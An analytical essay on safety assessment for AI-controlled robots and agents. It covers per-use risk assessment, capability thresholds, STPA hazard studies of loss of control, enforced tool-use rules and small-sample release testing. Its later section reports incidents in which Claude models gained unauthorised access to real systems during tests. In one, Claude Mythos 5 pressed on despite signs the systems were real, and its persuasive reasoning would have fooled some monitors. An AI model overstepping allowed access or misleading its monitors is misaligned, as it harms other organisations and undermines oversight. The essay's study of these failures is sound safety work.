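The claim about functions was weak in 2010, when an analyst could usually list a robot's modules and what each did. Many robots now learn their tasks from demonstrations. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview in Scientific American, describes how a person operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the results. The learned skills can also transfer to other robots. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a humanoid called Apollo could perform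 tasks taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot. An analyst can still diagram the cameras, the model and the motors, but nobody has a full list of what the model can do.

### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traces this to how engineers build such models. They design the training process, but that doesn't determine what the model learns. Engineers justify trust in ordinary safety-critical software partly by designing and checking it rigorously, and those methods reveal much less about a learned model.

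Khlaaf also argues that general-purpose models lack a defined operating domain, and that their many possible applications make it "intractable" to evaluate their safety as a whole. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

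Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain, the car industry's statement of the conditions in which a system should work, to describe a use of AI. The AI version has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as sensors or training data), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors have to consider every category, even if they see no risk in it.

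The severity of a model's error depends on how the model is used, so an assessment of the model alone cannot assign the error a single severity. If a model wrongly concludes from a photograph that a stove is cold, the mistake hardly matters in a caption, but it can start a fire if the model is directing a kitchen robot that then sets a plastic bowl on the stove.

This approach works well for a narrow use, but a use as broad as "household help" includes nearly everything that made the kitchen hard to analyse. Assessing each product separately can also miss a weakness they share. If a thousand products rely on one model, a flaw in it may appear in all of them at once, just as a manufacturing defect can make a set of identical valves fail together.

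### Analysing what the model can do

The companies building the most advanced models have mostly based their safety frameworks on model capabilities. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains that these frameworks set capability thresholds and commit the company to predetermined protective measures if a model becomes able to do something especially dangerous. The companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying dangers, but Mylius found no detailed description of a systematic method.

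Capability analysis has an advantage over Khlaaf's approach. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it can't do so in any application, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, limiting the force of the casting robot's arm protects people wherever they stand. But the argument holds only while the model lacks the ability, and it is little use when the system needs the dangerous ability to do its job, as a kitchen robot needs to be able to put a bowl on a flat surface.

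In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced models. These safety cases focus on catastrophes, which one framework defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard, should count only once it could do that much harm, and who should decide. They find it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

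Feakins and colleagues also object that many of these safety cases begin too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument. They want the safety case to cover development, release and use. Their worked example starts from two hazardous events the field already worries about: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and one that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The example therefore shows more about how to argue about known hazards than about how to find new ones.

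Calculating risk as probability times severity also works poorly for extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if an existential catastrophe has infinite severity, even a negligible probability seems to give an infinite risk. A well-guarded model and an unguarded one would then have the same calculated risk. They suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of making it slightly less likely, and no precaution would ever cost too much. Developers would still need a limit on the probability, and somebody would have to choose and justify it.

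### Looking for unsafe commands around the model

STPA, which searches for dangerous commands and their causes, lets analysts study the system around a model without listing everything the model can do. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an insulin controller that learns by trial and error, and image generators used for storyboards. The main steps still worked but needed adapting. For instance, people disagree about which pictures are harmful, whereas they agree that a plane crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues also added scenarios in which the system's capabilities change, which analysts of fixed machinery don't usually consider.

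Mylius applied STPA to an AI research agent inside a company and identified causes that included human and organisational ones, such as security staff who lacked the authority to enforce a shutdown. Such an analysis need not take enormous effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this judgement was made in hindsight.

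*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. They used public documents to model a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software, and looked for ways people could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop those changes in time. Their STPA model has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which takes instructions from the other two and acts on the code. They also used two related methods, STECA to examine written plans and FRAM to examine how everyday work varies.

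| Method | What it looks for | Example from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Gaps in who is responsible for what | The plans name someone who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can cut it back |
| STPA | Commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed | The oversight team stops the agent after it has already done harm |
| FRAM | Ordinary variation that weakens protection | A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one |

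Tests of the model alone would miss all three, as well as a subtler problem with code review. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and even when nothing has broken, a careful reviewer may end up checking that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The analysis was much less complete on responsibilities and probabilities. Four tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and deciding when to pause or restrict a model, had no named owner in the public documents, though companies may have assigned them privately. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on frequency or severity. They expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find other hazards. Analysts using FRAM also normally assume that technology behaves consistently and that nobody is working against the controls, but neither assumption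 is safe for an AI agent.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes of loss of control. They say their simple control loop doesn't yet cover several AI agents acting together, systems that modify their own training, controllers that combine people and AI, or systems with no single controller. An analyst who can't identify who or what is in control can't complete STPA's second step, drawing the control structure.

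Analysts increasingly use AI for hazard analysis itself. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest loss scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI analysis tool. It identifies hazards that an analyst looking only at the machine under study would have no reason to list, including unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

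### A calendar with enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) made more progress by choosing a much smaller system, an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then tells the user's colleagues about the appointment.

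From an adapted form of STPA, they derived the requirement that emails must not reveal private information without permission. They turned this into a rule that anything labelled private to a recipient must not reach the email tool. A separate program would enforce the rule, so it would hold whatever the model wrote. An automated checker then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a simplified version of the system. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them.

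The guarantee depends on the labels. If someone marks the appointment as public, the system can send it to the whole office without breaking a rule. Doshi and colleagues accepted less autonomy in return for stronger guarantees by choosing a narrow agent, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything.

### Robots run by general-purpose models

WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz was testing the humanoid robot Apollo for jobs such as carrying components and helping workers on the production line. An analyst can set many of the necessary limits in a factory because the parts and the job are known in advance.

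Even for a single robot, success at one task may reveal little about performance on a similar one. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2, a model that can control a humanoid's whole body. The Apollo humanoid unscrewed a light bulb with 92 percent success but screwed one in with only 36 percent. It picked objects up from a shelf with 76 percent success and from the floor with 46 percent. An analyst who grouped these tasks as "handling bulbs" or "picking up objects" would miss the differences between them. The figures also don't measure safety, because a success rate counts a failed pickup the same way whether the robot leaves the object on the shelf or drops it on someone's foot.

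Performance also depends on the control system between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for movement. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that these models issue commands slowly. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and its model takes two seconds to respond, the robot travels 2 metres before a new command arrives, so a faster system has to be able to stop it.

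### Recognising a danger while busy with a task

Ertle's small robot carried toxic solvent close past a person because no safety principle covered toxic substances. A general-purpose model might identify a dangerous combination that no engineer had listed, because the large amount of ordinary text used to train it probably included warnings about solvents, melting plastic and mixed cleaning products. It is less certain that the model would act on that information in the middle of a job.

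A case from computer security gives some reason for doubt. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The tests also ran without the safeguards used on released models, as is standard for such tests. The tests relied on network isolation that wasn't in place, much as the casting cell relied on a gate switch that somebody had taped over.

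Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found fault with the models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to interpret it correctly. The model could recognise the signs but discounted them during the task. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this behaviour because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

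### Limits, monitors and small numbers

Limiting a model's uses still works if something other than the model enforces the limit. The rules around the calendar agent enforce such a limit, and a fence around a robot on a production line would too. A written instruction is weaker, since the model may misinterpret it or the instruction may be wrong. But a strict limit on a household robot removes much of what the buyer paid for. A maker could reduce that loss by restricting the robot only around particular dangers. For example, a device could keep the robot away from the stove when the stove is hot but leave it free to tidy the other rooms.

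Monitoring outcomes may carry over even better, because engineers can enforce a limit on speed, force or temperature without knowing what the model has learned, provided the robot has suitable sensors. The interview in Scientific American describes robots at the company Physical Intelligence that learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter using vision alone. Monitoring their contact force would require adding force sensors.

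Models can monitor tasks too, but with less precision. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that identifies key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, that error is about 29 millilitres, enough to overflow a nearly full cup. Such a model could help a robot do its job well, but it shouldn't be the only protection against scalding.

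A monitor that relies on the controller's account of events may repeat the controller's mistakes. Anthropic found that one group of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning made a persuasive case that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

Staged release is already under way for some robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google is working with more than 100 trusted testers. Testing by such a small group may provide only limited evidence of safety. Suppose 100 testers each give a robot 50 instructions a day for 60 days and nobody is injured. By the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, those 300,000 instructions would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one instruction in 100,000 causes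 an injury. If 100,000 robots were used at the same rate, that limit would still allow up to 50 injuries a day.

Even that claim holds only if customers ask for the same kinds of things as the testers did, in similar places. Testing a robot mostly by having it move boxes around a laboratory provides little evidence about how it will behave in a kitchen. As with Waymo's software releases, the count also has to restart when a new model changes how the robot behaves. A maker could release the robot for a few jobs at first and add others as evidence accumulates, with a separate assessment of the kind Khlaaf proposed at each stage.
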